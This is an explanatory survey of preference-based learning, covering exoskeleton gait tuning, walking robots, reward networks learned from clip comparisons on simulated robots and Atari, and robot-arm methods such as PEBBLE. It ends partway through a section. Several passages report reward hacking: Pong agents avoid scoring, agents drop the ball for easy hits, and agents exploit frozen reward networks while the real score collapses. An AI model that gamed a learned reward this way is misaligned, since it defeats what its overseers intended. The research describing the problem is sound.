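CoSpar keeps an estimate for every gait in the library, and the library grows quickly with the number of settings. With ten values for each of six settings, it would hold a million gaits. The table of correlations between them would have a trillion entries, and CoSpar needs that table every time it updates its estimates. With four settings, the computation took inconveniently long for someone waiting in an exoskeleton, and with five or more it was infeasible.

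In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this with an algorithm called LineCoSpar. Before each trial, it draws a new line in a random direction through the gait currently estimated to be best. Moving along the line might make the steps longer and slower while tilting the pelvis a little. The algorithm updates its preference estimates only for the points on this line and the gaits it already has feedback on, then chooses the next gait to try from among them. If the line has ten points, the algorithm chooses from at most 68 gaits on the thirtieth trial.

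A single line will usually miss the wearer's favourite gait, but each new line is another chance to improve on the best gait so far. The approach is especially efficient when preferences for different settings are correlated, for example when people who like short steps also like quick ones. LineCoSpar also replaces CoSpar's curve with a logistic curve, which makes it a Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable noise level. Tucker and colleagues found that the logistic curve worked better.

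Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton tested LineCoSpar on Atalante. The program adjusted the length, duration, width and height of their steps and two angles of the pelvis. Preparation took an hour, and the walking tests took about another hour. Each person completed 30 trials and then, without being told that anything had changed, compared the predicted best gait with four random gaits. Participants preferred the predicted gait in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four of them preferred it every time, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it only once.

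Guessing would produce 20 or more wins less than one time in a thousand. But a gait can beat most random gaits without being the volunteer's favourite. If a volunteer answers consistently, a gait they like better than five-sixths of all the gaits in the range will win 20 of 24 comparisons with random gaits on average. The program evidently found good gaits for most of the volunteers, but the test can't show that it found their favourites. The volunteers also didn't compare the predicted gait with a good standard gait or with one that an experienced operator had picked for them.

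Tucker and colleagues then looked for a formula to explain the participants' choices. In statically stable walking, the body's centre of mass stays above the area of support, so the walker could stop mid-step without falling. In dynamic walking, the centre of mass moves outside that area, and the next step prevents a fall. A measure that favours dynamic walking predicted all of participant 1's choices but only 12.5 per cent of participant 5's. One that favours static stability predicted all of participant 5's choices and half of participant 1's.

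These two people apparently wanted opposite kinds of stability, so a single standard gait would probably not suit everyone. The researchers also concluded that the other five participants all favoured dynamic stability, but their figures only partly support this. The dynamic measure predicted 37.5 per cent of participant 6's choices, while the static measure predicted 75 per cent. Neither measure predicted participant 3's choices better than chance.

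Every participant in both Atalante studies was able-bodied, although the machine is for people with impaired legs. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences and left studying those preferences to future work. Someone with little feeling in their legs would presumably have to judge a gait by other signs, such as how steady the upper body feels.

### Exoskeletons that only assist

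In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) tuned the eWalk, a 5 kg device that helps move the thighs backwards and forwards. Six settings determined how strongly it pushed in each direction, when each push peaked and how quickly it built up. The researchers used the weighted-sum model, with the settings as features, rather than a Gaussian process.

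Eight healthy people each made 12 comparisons while walking on a treadmill at 1.1 metres per second. For each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with one kind of assistance, 5 seconds with none and 20 seconds with another. Each person walked for nine minutes, not counting the time they took to answer. The program chose the pairs from a batch of 40 random combinations of settings.

The researchers then compared each person's preferred assistance with versions in which they had changed the strength of the push by 2 newton metres or its timing by 7 per cent of the walking cycle. This is a harder test than a comparison with random settings, because the altered version keeps much of what the person liked. Most participants consistently chose the original, but four of the eight did not when the researchers altered how quickly the push built up. Ramella and colleagues conclude that people care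 less about this setting when the peak comes at the right time with the right strength. Another possible explanation is that 12 answers were too few to determine which setting each person preferred.

All participants ended up with an early peak in the backward push, on average at 10.9 per cent of the walking cycle, close to the 10 per cent where the allowed range began. They may have preferred an even earlier peak, but the weighted sum may also have contributed, because it is always highest at one end of a range. Ramella and colleagues list the assumption of a weighted sum among the study's limitations.

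A program that starts from scratch with every wearer learns nothing from earlier ones. A 2023 study in *Science Robotics* by Lee and colleagues addressed this for ankle exoskeletons. According to *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Lee and colleagues first trained a neural network on other people's comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model, then used it to help find four settings for each new wearer over 50 rounds. The times that Schäfer and colleagues give imply that participants spent roughly 28 seconds on each setting, so 50 comparisons would take about 45 minutes of walking. Liu and colleagues object that such a network needs a lot of data from other people and may not work well for someone new.

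Their own program goes back to using a separate Gaussian process for each person. It needs fewer trials because it draws more of its candidate settings from regions the person already seems to like. It tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds, with a validation accuracy of 90.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues tested the resulting assistance on a treadmill and outdoors, where the controller estimated the person's walking speed and adjusted the push to match. Energy use was 14.5 to 15.4 per cent lower than in unassisted walking. This result is useful outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from personalisation, since a standard setting might also have reduced energy use.

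One person's experience with a prosthesis shows why it matters which settings the optimised one is compared with. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, the participant tried each setting for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the last. Afterwards, they could request the optimised setting, a generic one and the one where the search had started, in any order. They preferred the starting point. A comparison with random settings could easily have missed this, though we can't tell from one person how often it happens.

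Participants in the study by Schäfer and colleagues adjusted the timings themselves with a thumbstick, without an algorithm, until they were satisfied, usually after about 30 settings. This is a serious alternative for anyone who can feel what each setting does. But in 97.5 per cent of cases participants changed only one timing at a time, and some explored just a small part of the range. Schäfer and colleagues therefore recommend that an algorithm guide the search using the person's feedback. A study in which the same people try both methods could show which one they prefer and how long each takes.

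### Preferences that change with practice and speed

Walking in an exoskeleton is a skill, and people may want different assistance once they have learned it. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people's energy use stopped falling significantly after about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days. The LineCoSpar volunteers had about an hour in Atalante, and the eWalk users had ten minutes of practice before the comparison session, so the settings they preferred may reflect their inexperience.

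Both CoSpar and LineCoSpar assume that the wearer's preferences stay the same throughout. If someone dislikes long steps in the first ten minutes because they are afraid of falling, those answers still count in full at the end of an hour-long session. CoSpar's formula allows a different noise level for each answer, so an engineer could give older answers less weight. Tucker and colleagues list preferences that change over time as a direction for future research.

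A setting that feels right at a slow walk may feel wrong at a fast one, and learning each speed separately multiplies the number of trials. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, extended the Gaussian process so that answers at one speed also inform the estimates at other speeds. Their model multiplies the correlation between two settings by the correlation between the two walking speeds, so an answer has less effect on the estimates as the difference in speed grows.

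The researchers tested this on recorded answers from nine healthy adults who used ankle or elbow exoskeletons. The ankle study varied walking speed, and the elbow study varied the load and how tired the participant's arm was. Nearby conditions tended to produce similar preferences. With five trials per condition, sharing answers between conditions raised the correlation between the program's estimates and the preferences estimated from all the data from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Without sharing, the program would have needed about eight trials per condition for the ankle and about six for the elbow to do as well.

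The saving is modest, and in simulations, sharing made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly between conditions. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown a benefit when the program chooses the trials while someone is wearing the exoskeleton.

### Walking robots with a human judge

Engineers face a similar tuning problem with walking robots. An optimiser can compute a gait that is stable in a mathematical model, but the real robot's feet slip and its parts flex. Engineers then adjust the optimiser's constraints by hand until the robot walks well, which takes a lot of time and experience.

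*Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots* (Tucker, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2020) used a version of LineCoSpar to tune the gait of AMBER-3M, a two-legged robot on a treadmill. The program adjusted five constraints: walking speed, step length, how high the foot lifts, when it has to reach that height, and how fast it lands. The allowed values give 7,840 combinations. In each round, the optimiser computed two gaits and the robot tried both. An operator disturbed the robot to see how well it coped, then chose the better gait. The method did not collect the operator's suggestions for changing the gait, because it is hard to predict how a change in a constraint will affect the walk.

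The operator followed a fixed order of priorities. The first was being able to walk at all, followed by coping with changes in treadmill speed and other disturbances, then avoiding harsh noise, and finally the look of the walk.

With rigid feet, the robot tried 27 different gaits over 30 rounds. The mechanical cost of transport, which measures energy used for the distance covered, was 0.26 for the gait the program ranked highest and 0.74 for the one it ranked lowest. The operator hadn't measured energy, but efficient walking apparently looked or sounded better. The ranking didn't consistently match efficiency, though, since a gait from the middle had a cost of transport of 0.95.

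The researchers then fitted springy feet without giving the optimiser any information about the springs. Many of the early gaits couldn't walk at all. The robot tried 37 gaits over 50 rounds and first used the eventual favourite in round 42. The result shows that an operator's comparisons can make up for an error in the model.

Tucker and colleagues say their method takes significantly less time than tuning by hand, but they don't report how long an expert would have needed on the same robot. In a fair test, both methods would get the same number of hours on the robot, and a second operator would judge the results without knowing which method produced them.

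*POLAR* lists other machines that researchers have tuned with preferences, including the two-legged robot Cassie, the four-legged Unitree A1, and AMPRO3, a powered prosthesis with two motors. For AMPRO3, as for AMBER-3M, the program adjusted the constraints of a gait optimiser, and Tucker and colleagues describe the resulting walk as stable, efficient and natural. They don't compare the results with hand-tuning for any of these machines. With a prosthesis, who judges the walk also matters, because an observer can see whether it looks natural but can't feel how the leg presses on the wearer.

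## Learning a reward network from short clips: simulated robots and Atari games

The exoskeleton programs picked from walks that engineers had computed beforehand, and the driving programs weighed features that engineers had listed. Neither approach works when a policy has to choose every movement and nobody knows which features matter. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the feature list with a neural network that computes the reward from the agent's observations, such as the pixels of a video game. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this work among the origins of the method companies now use to train language models.

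### How the loop works

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in a simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward predicted by the reward network. In the second, a program cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recordings and shows them to a person, who picks the better one. The third process refits the reward network to these answers as they arrive, using the Bradley-Terry model.

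At first the policy acts at random, so the first clips show a robot twitching on the floor. A quarter of the robot comparisons and 500 of the Atari ones came from this stage. After that, the rate of new comparisons fell by about half each time the number of training steps doubled. The reward has to be reasonable from the beginning, or the policy learns the wrong thing, but the network also needs new labels whenever the agent reaches situations that no earlier clip showed.

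The two clips in a pair usually start from different situations, unlike the short runs that Wilson and colleagues compared, so one clip might look better only because the agent was already in a good position. Christiano and colleagues told labellers to ignore how the agent had reached that position and judge only what happened in the clip.

They fitted an ensemble of three reward networks, each to a different random sample of the labels, and trained the policy on the average of their predictions. To choose questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each network predict which clip the person would prefer, and showed the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks give clip A a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred, the person's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. Every network gives two identical clips a 50 per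 cent chance each, so this rule avoids the useless questions that volume removal favours. It can still pick a pair that a person finds hard to judge, since the networks' predictions may vary over a difference that nobody can see.

The method saves human effort because the reward network scores nearly all of the agent's behaviour. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 of those steps, or about half a per cent.

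### Nearly matching the true reward on simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues first tested the loop on eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks included balancing a pole, reaching for a target with an arm, and making several simple robots move forward, among them a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". Each task already had a numeric reward, which the researchers hid from the agent.

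The researchers also removed other clues. Some tasks normally end when the robot falls over, and the agent could learn from this that falling matters, so they let the simulation continue. They dropped the penalty for large motor forces because a person watching a video can't see those forces.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, although their progress was less steady. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per question on average, so 700 answers took 35 to 58 minutes. Human labels were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones, ranging from half as effective to equally effective depending on the task.

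On the ant task, human labels did significantly better than simulated ones. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the ant stood upright, and this helped the agent learn to walk. The hidden reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but this bonus was less useful. The advantage came from the instruction, so it is weak evidence about people's own judgement.

The contractors had similar rules for the other robots. For the hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further right, and to use its height to break near-ties. The experiment therefore shows that people without technical training can convey a goal someone else has defined, but it is weaker evidence that they can convey a goal only they can recognise.

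The human results also come from a single run per task, while the others are averages of five, so small differences between the results from human and simulated labels could easily be chance. An author labelled the clips for two tasks, the arm and a running robot called Half-Cheetah, because time was short. On the hopper task, progress was irregular because one contractor didn't keep to the labelling schedule.

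### Mixed results on Atari

The Atari agents saw only the screen, with the score blacked out. The researchers asked contractors to play each game for five minutes before labelling, since short clips of an unfamiliar game are hard to understand. They collected 5,500 human labels for each of seven games.

The agents improved substantially on most games but often did worse than agents trained on the true score. With only 3,300 simulated labels, they came close to that level on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated labels never reached it. Human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. Possible reasons for the shortfall include mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow part of the game.

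With human labels, the agent never learned to clear the first level of Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, also lists Breakout as a failure.

Enduro, a racing game, was the main success. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never overtakes another car, so it has little chance to learn that overtaking earns points. Human labellers preferred clips in which the agent got closer to passing a car, even if it didn't pass, and this gave the agent feedback it could learn from. The agent trained on these preferences did better than one trained on the true score with a similar learning algorithm, and Leike and colleagues describe its play as superhuman.

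That success depended partly on the learning algorithm. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, switched to deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible action. With simulated labels alone, their agent scored about 1,600 on Enduro, where the 2017 agent had scored 0, but the 2017 agent had scored higher on Qbert and BeamRider. So a poor result on one game may come from a weakness in the algorithm that trains the policy and have little to do with the labels.

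In the 2017 work, 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit. That conclusion was reasonable for a simulated game with cheap labellers, but much less so for tasks that only an expert can judge.

### The backflip and other behaviours without a reward

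The researchers then taught three behaviours for which the simulators had no reward:

- The hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.
- Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
- The Enduro car learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for much of the game but got confused when the background changed.

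Christiano and colleagues gave these labels themselves and judged the results by watching videos. The videos are convincing evidence that the hopper can flip, but nobody measured how often it failed or tested whether someone unfamiliar with the method could teach it as quickly.

The hour of labelling also doesn't include the robot's practice time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, which ran much faster than real time. A real hopper would have needed almost three days of continuous practice.

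The same post reports that the researchers also wrote a reward formula for the backflip by hand, which took two hours. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the hopper's height, the work its joints do and its backward movement. The resulting robot did flip, so such a formula is possible, but OpenAI found its movements much less elegant than those learned from comparisons. The example suggests that comparisons can be quicker and produce better-looking movement, although the evidence is limited to one formula and the researchers' own taste.

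### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced one part of their method at a time to find out what each contributed. They used simulated labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for most of the Atari runs, and repeated each experiment several times.

Replacing clips with single frames on the robot tasks sharply reduced performance, and matching the original would have taken many more comparisons. A single frame of a hopper in mid-air doesn't show whether it is about to land or crash. The network learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand any clip, and beyond a certain length, their answering time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which answering time grew this way.

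In one experiment, the simulated labeller reported the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the network learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the totals varied widely in size. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. Because a program supplied the scores, the experiment could test which labels are easier for a network to fit, but not whether people give comparisons more consistently than scores.

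Choosing pairs of clips by how much the ensemble disagreed about them did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues later dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random choice and slowed down the fitting.

The timing of the labels mattered. When the network received all its labels at the start of training, it learned only part of the true reward, and the policy sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Clips from early in training contain many lost points and few winning shots, which may be why the network learned only that losing points was bad.

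Leike and colleagues describe the rallies as reward hacking. As the agent explores, it reaches situations that nobody has labelled, and the network has to estimate their reward. If an estimate is too high, training steers the policy toward that situation. While people are still labelling clips, they will soon see the new behaviour and can reject it.

### Adding demonstrations

An agent can't learn from comparisons about behavior it never tries. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb ladders, avoid enemies and fetch a key before earning any points, and an agent that starts with random moves produces only clips of early deaths. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress on this game or on *Private Eye*.

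They therefore began with recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari titles, with three to nine games' worth of play for each. The policy first learned to imitate these recordings and then trained on a reward network fitted to comparisons. Throughout, the policy incurred a penalty whenever it rated another action nearly as high as the expert's. In some runs the program also created labels automatically by assuming that any expert clip was better than a clip from the early policy.

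The full schedule used 6,800 labels, or about nine hours of work at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour. Most experiments used simulated labels. Combining demonstrations with labels beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. The table gives average scores for the expert, for agents trained with demonstrations plus simulated and automatic labels, and for agents given the same demonstrations and the true score.

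| Game | Expert | Demonstrations and labels | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

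Ibarz and colleagues call the results on Pong and Enduro superhuman, but the expert was weak at both games and lost at Pong on average. On most of the other games, the agent scored far below the expert.

A reward fitted to comparisons can fail to teach an agent what matters most in a game, as in Seaquest. The player's submarine has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to do so. The researchers had again hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, which was less than the agent gained by staying down and shooting. Bringing divers to the surface earns far more than shooting, but a comparison records only which clip is better, so a labeller gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100.

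Contractors also labelled clips for all nine games. Agents trained on their labels did better than those trained on simulated labels only on Beamrider, and did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. They also made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of their answers, which hardly affected performance in most games but seriously reduced it in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

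This contradicts the optimistic reading of the 2017 results, in which people helped the agent by rewarding progress along the way. Rewarding progress helped on Enduro but did harm on Pong. Both sets of human results come from single runs, so they don't show how often it does harm.

### Reward hacking with a frozen network

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward networks from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones on any game, even though they had a good reward from the first step. On *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* they did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed.

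The original agents had trained alongside the network, so whenever one found a loophole, the labeller soon saw clips of it. The new agents reached situations the original ones had never visited, and nobody corrected the network's predictions there. A reward network can therefore work well for the agent it was trained with and still be unsafe to reuse for another.

When labelling continued during training, the researchers saw this only temporarily, mostly when the labels contained many errors. They concluded that continued feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari. However, the labeller has to stay available throughout training. In the experiments with people, new clips were ready about every six hours. The labeller also has to be able to recognise the loophole in a clip of less than two seconds.

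### One video instead of many comparisons

A person who wants a backflip can often show a video of one. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019) used a video as the goal, which gave human raters a shared reference point. They watched clips of the hopper's movement, each about 0.3 seconds long, and rated how similar each was to the video from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict the ratings, and its predictions served as the reward.

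They compared this with the 2017 method, giving each method 350 human answers, and scored each agent's best eight-second run with OpenAI's backflip formula. The agent trained on similarity ratings scored 3,365 and did two backflips, while the agent trained on comparisons scored 2,064 and did one. An agent trained directly on the formula scored 19,860 but also did two backflips, which suggests that the formula poorly measures how many flips a robot completes.

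The comparison favours the new method in several ways. The 2017 backflip took 900 answers, so 350 may have been too few. The demonstration video came from the agent trained on the formula, so the new method still depended on a reward that someone had written. The results also include only the best run for each method, and a difference of one backflip could be luck.

Gandhi and colleagues did without a formula in another test, in which the hopper learned a backflip from 365 ratings and a YouTube video of a person. They show frames of the result but no score. A video is a quick way to explain a movement that someone has already performed, but comparisons remain more useful for goals that nobody has filmed, such as keeping level with traffic in Enduro.

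### What later work changed

Researchers soon turned the backflip, originally a goal without a formula, into a standard test with a known reward. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), for example, describes a simulated labeller that uses a hand-written backflip reward from the 2017 team.

Language models have also made it easier to write the formula. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a model wrote reward code for a front flip and a backflip. The backflip code rewards rotation and penalises touching the ground with anything but the foot. People may still be needed to choose between such formulas. In *ICPL* (2024), for example, a humanoid robot had to learn to jump. A simple measure of height off the ground would probably have favoured a robot that just lifted one leg. A volunteer chose a clip in which the robot seemed to be trying to jump with both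 legs, although it never left the ground. After further rounds, the robot learned to bend its legs and jump much as a person does, and 17 of 20 people preferred the result to one produced without feedback.

Researchers have also changed the reward network. A network that scores each step separately can't distinguish the first rotation of a double backflip from the second, because the body moves the same way in both. The network in *Preference Transformer* (2023) also takes the preceding steps as input and learns how much weight to give each step. With it, the hopper learned a double backflip from 300 human comparisons, while an agent whose reward network scored each step separately failed.

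The same study qualifies the finding that labels must arrive during training. Its main experiments used recorded data, and the researchers labelled between 100 and 1,000 randomly chosen pairs once, before training the policy. On walking and hopping tasks, the average score was 83.7, compared with 84.4 for training on the true reward. On harder tasks, in which the ant had to find its way through a maze, the scores were 49.4 and 58.8. Fixed labels probably did less harm here because the policy learned from the same recordings that the labels came from, so it had less opportunity to enter unlabelled situations.

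*Preference Transformer* also gives a reason to distrust tests with simulated labels. In one pair of clips, the simulated labeller preferred the clip where the ant got closer to the goal but had flipped onto its back, while the human labeller preferred the other. On the walking and hopping tasks, a network that scored each step separately, as in 2017, reached 79.6 with simulated labels and 62.4 with human ones. The human labellers were the researchers, so this gap may not be typical of other people.

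*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent Atari results with human labels, also using recorded data. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game. The program selected pairs of clips where its estimates of future reward differed most, which is more selective than using differences in estimates of immediate reward. For example, the network's estimates may differ on which of two game-ending moves is worse, but a good policy will make neither, so comparing them is of little use.

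The agent scored 17.8 on Pong, 257 on Breakout and 13,535 on Q*bert, and beat four other preference-based methods on all five games tested. It did well on Q*bert, where the 2017 agent had failed, and used 750 answers rather than 5,500. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because the 2026 agent could learn from recordings of the game, while the 2017 agent had to discover how to play.

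Other researchers have reduced the number of human answers in different ways. *Preference VLM* (2025), for instance, reports matching an earlier method with half as much human feedback by letting a vision-language model label some of the pairs. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people still compare short clips, which share the same start, goal and obstacles, but they also record the reasons for their choice. The policy trains on both the learned reward and an ordinary task reward, so the comparisons only have to supply what the task reward leaves out.

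## Robot arms: learning manipulation from fewer comparisons

Even when a simulated hopper moves at random, it falls, slides or hops, which gives a labeller something to compare. A robot arm that moves at random mostly waves in the air and seldom touches the object it should move. If the task is to open a drawer and neither clip shows the hand near it, the labeller has little reason to prefer either clip. Many tasks also have stages. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that nobody can give feedback on where an arm puts a block until the arm has learned to grasp one.

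Arm tasks need more labels than walking and running tasks. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) ran the same algorithm, PEBBLE, on both and compared the results with those of agents trained on the true reward. With 500 simulated labels, three walking and running robots reached 56 to 86 per cent of the true-reward performance. With 10,000 labels, an arm reached 66 per cent at pressing a button and 28 per cent at sweeping a puck into a hole. A version of the 2017 method, which learns from comparisons of clips, reached 18 and 16 per cent on the same arm tasks.

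Training on a real arm is also slow. Most of the experiments below use several hundred thousand steps, and some use a million. At ten actions a second, a million steps would take 28 hours of continuous movement, and someone would have to put the object back after every attempt. So researchers usually train the policy in simulation and then transfer it to hardware.

Most of this work uses Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm opens doors, closes windows or pushes objects. A scripted labeller answers queries using each task's hand-written reward, and a separate test checks whether the arm succeeded. In the standard version, the policy receives the exact positions of the hand and the object, so it doesn't have to find them in a camera image.

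### PEBBLE: exploring first and re-scoring old experience

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two changes to the 2017 loop. The first is a period of exploration before anyone answers a question. During this period the agent's reward at each step is

r = log ‖s − sₖ‖

where s is the current situation, written as a list of numbers, and sₖ is its k-th nearest neighbour among all the situations stored so far. The arm earns little for returning to a familiar pose and more for reaching a new one. Moving the drawer also changes the situation, so the arm has some incentive to touch things. When the questions begin, the clips show a wider range of more coherent movements than a random policy would produce. But this reward is just as high for reaching into an empty corner, provided that the arm hasn't been there before.

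The second change lets the agent reuse old experience. The learning algorithms in the 2017 work trained only on recent experience and then discarded it, which wastes data but copes well with a changing reward. PEBBLE instead stores every step, along with the reward model's score for it, in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. These scores go out of date when the reward model learns from new labels, so PEBBLE recomputes them for the whole buffer after every update to the model.

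Suppose the hand is just above a drawer handle, and the buffer contains many steps in which it rose from there and many in which it moved down to the handle. The first reward model, trained on clips of the arm waving about, assigns a reward of 0.6 to rising and 0.2 to lowering. After another round of labels, the new model assigns them 0.1 and 0.7. The learning algorithm estimates an action's value by adding its reward to the discounted value of what follows. For simplicity, assume that later value is 2.0 in both cases and the discount factor is 0.99.

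| Stored step | Old reward | Estimated value | New reward | Estimated value after re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand rises | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.58 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.08 |
| Hand lowers to the handle | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.18 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.68 |

With the old rewards, training pushes the policy to raise the hand. With the new ones, it pushes the policy to lower it.

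Without re-scoring, new experience would correct the policy only slowly. If the buffer holds 100,000 steps and the arm adds 5,000 before the next round of labels, old steps outnumber new ones 20 to 1. Assuming each movement is as common in the new experience as in the old, the average stored reward is (20 × 0.6 + 0.1) / 21 = 0.58 for rising and (20 × 0.2 + 0.7) / 21 = 0.22 for lowering, so the policy would still learn to raise the hand. Re-scoring corrects all 100,000 steps at once and needs no further answers from the labeller or movements from the arm. However, it can't help if the hand has never been near the handle.

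Lee and colleagues report that PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on walking and manipulation tasks. They also used feedback from people to teach behaviours that are hard to describe with a reward. For arms, though, these methods needed far more labels than a person could reasonably give. According to Hejna and Sadigh, PEBBLE needed 25,000 artificial labels to learn to open a drawer, and earlier work used up to 50,000 on some Meta-World tasks. The 2017 contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and at that rate 25,000 labels would take 21 to 35 hours.

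### Using unlabelled clips and earlier tasks

The buffer contains far more clips than people will label, so *SURF* (2022) uses the reward model to label some of them. If the model gives one clip in a pair a 97 per cent chance of being preferred and the threshold is 95 per cent, the program adds that prediction to the training data as a *pseudo-label*. It ignores pairs that fall below the threshold. It also creates altered copies of clips, a technique called data augmentation, to get more training examples from each label.

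When a confident model is wrong, its pseudo-labels reinforce the mistake. The confidence threshold reduces this risk only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. As a baseline in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), SURF still had a budget of 2,000 labels for pressing a button and 5,000 for sweeping a puck into a hole. These labels came from a script rather than a person.

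Metcalf and colleagues used the unlabelled experience differently, by training part of their reward network to also predict what happens after each action. This needs no labels because the buffer records what happened next. The network can then treat two actions as similar when they have similar results. With 10,000 simulated labels, this raised performance on the sweeping task from 28 to 47 per cent of the true-reward level. On the button-pressing task, it made no difference with 10,000 labels but raised performance from 37 to 49 per cent with 2,500. These results come from the better of two versions. The other worked well on the walking robots but failed completely on both arm tasks.

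Hejna and Sadigh instead reused data from earlier tasks. A reward model that has learned about opening windows and drawers already contains much of what it needs for doors, for example that the hand should approach the handle. They trained it with a technique called *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights ψ that a few labels can quickly adapt to a new task. For each earlier task i, with labels Dᵢ, the program makes a small trial adjustment to the weights and measures how well the adjusted model fits:

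ψᵢ′ = ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ)

L is the cross-entropy loss, ∇L is the direction in which it increases fastest, and α is the size of the adjustment. Training then changes ψ to lower the total loss of the adjusted models ψᵢ′. Ordinary pretraining would minimise the loss of ψ itself, which might produce a reward that fits the old tasks well on average but is hard to adapt to a new one.

The researchers pretrained the model on ten tasks and tested it on six new ones in Meta-World. For each new task, they used a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budget. The arm succeeded almost every time on nearly all the new tasks, and it eventually did as well as an arm trained on the true reward on every task except the button one. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels.

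After each round of labeling, the program reset the model to its pretrained weights and adapted it again using every label so far. This worked better than continuing from the latest weights, probably because continuing gives too much influence to the early labels, which come from clips of clumsy movement.

The twentyfold reduction in comparisons doesn't count the data for the ten earlier tasks. In these experiments, the pretraining labels came from known rewards, so engineers had already written ten rewards. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that a robot with policies for its old tasks could instead get labels by treating clips from its door policy as better at opening doors than clips from any other policy. A factory or laboratory with years of recorded work might therefore get the reduction with little extra work. A team training a robot for the first time would have no earlier tasks to pretrain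 on.

### Which clips to show

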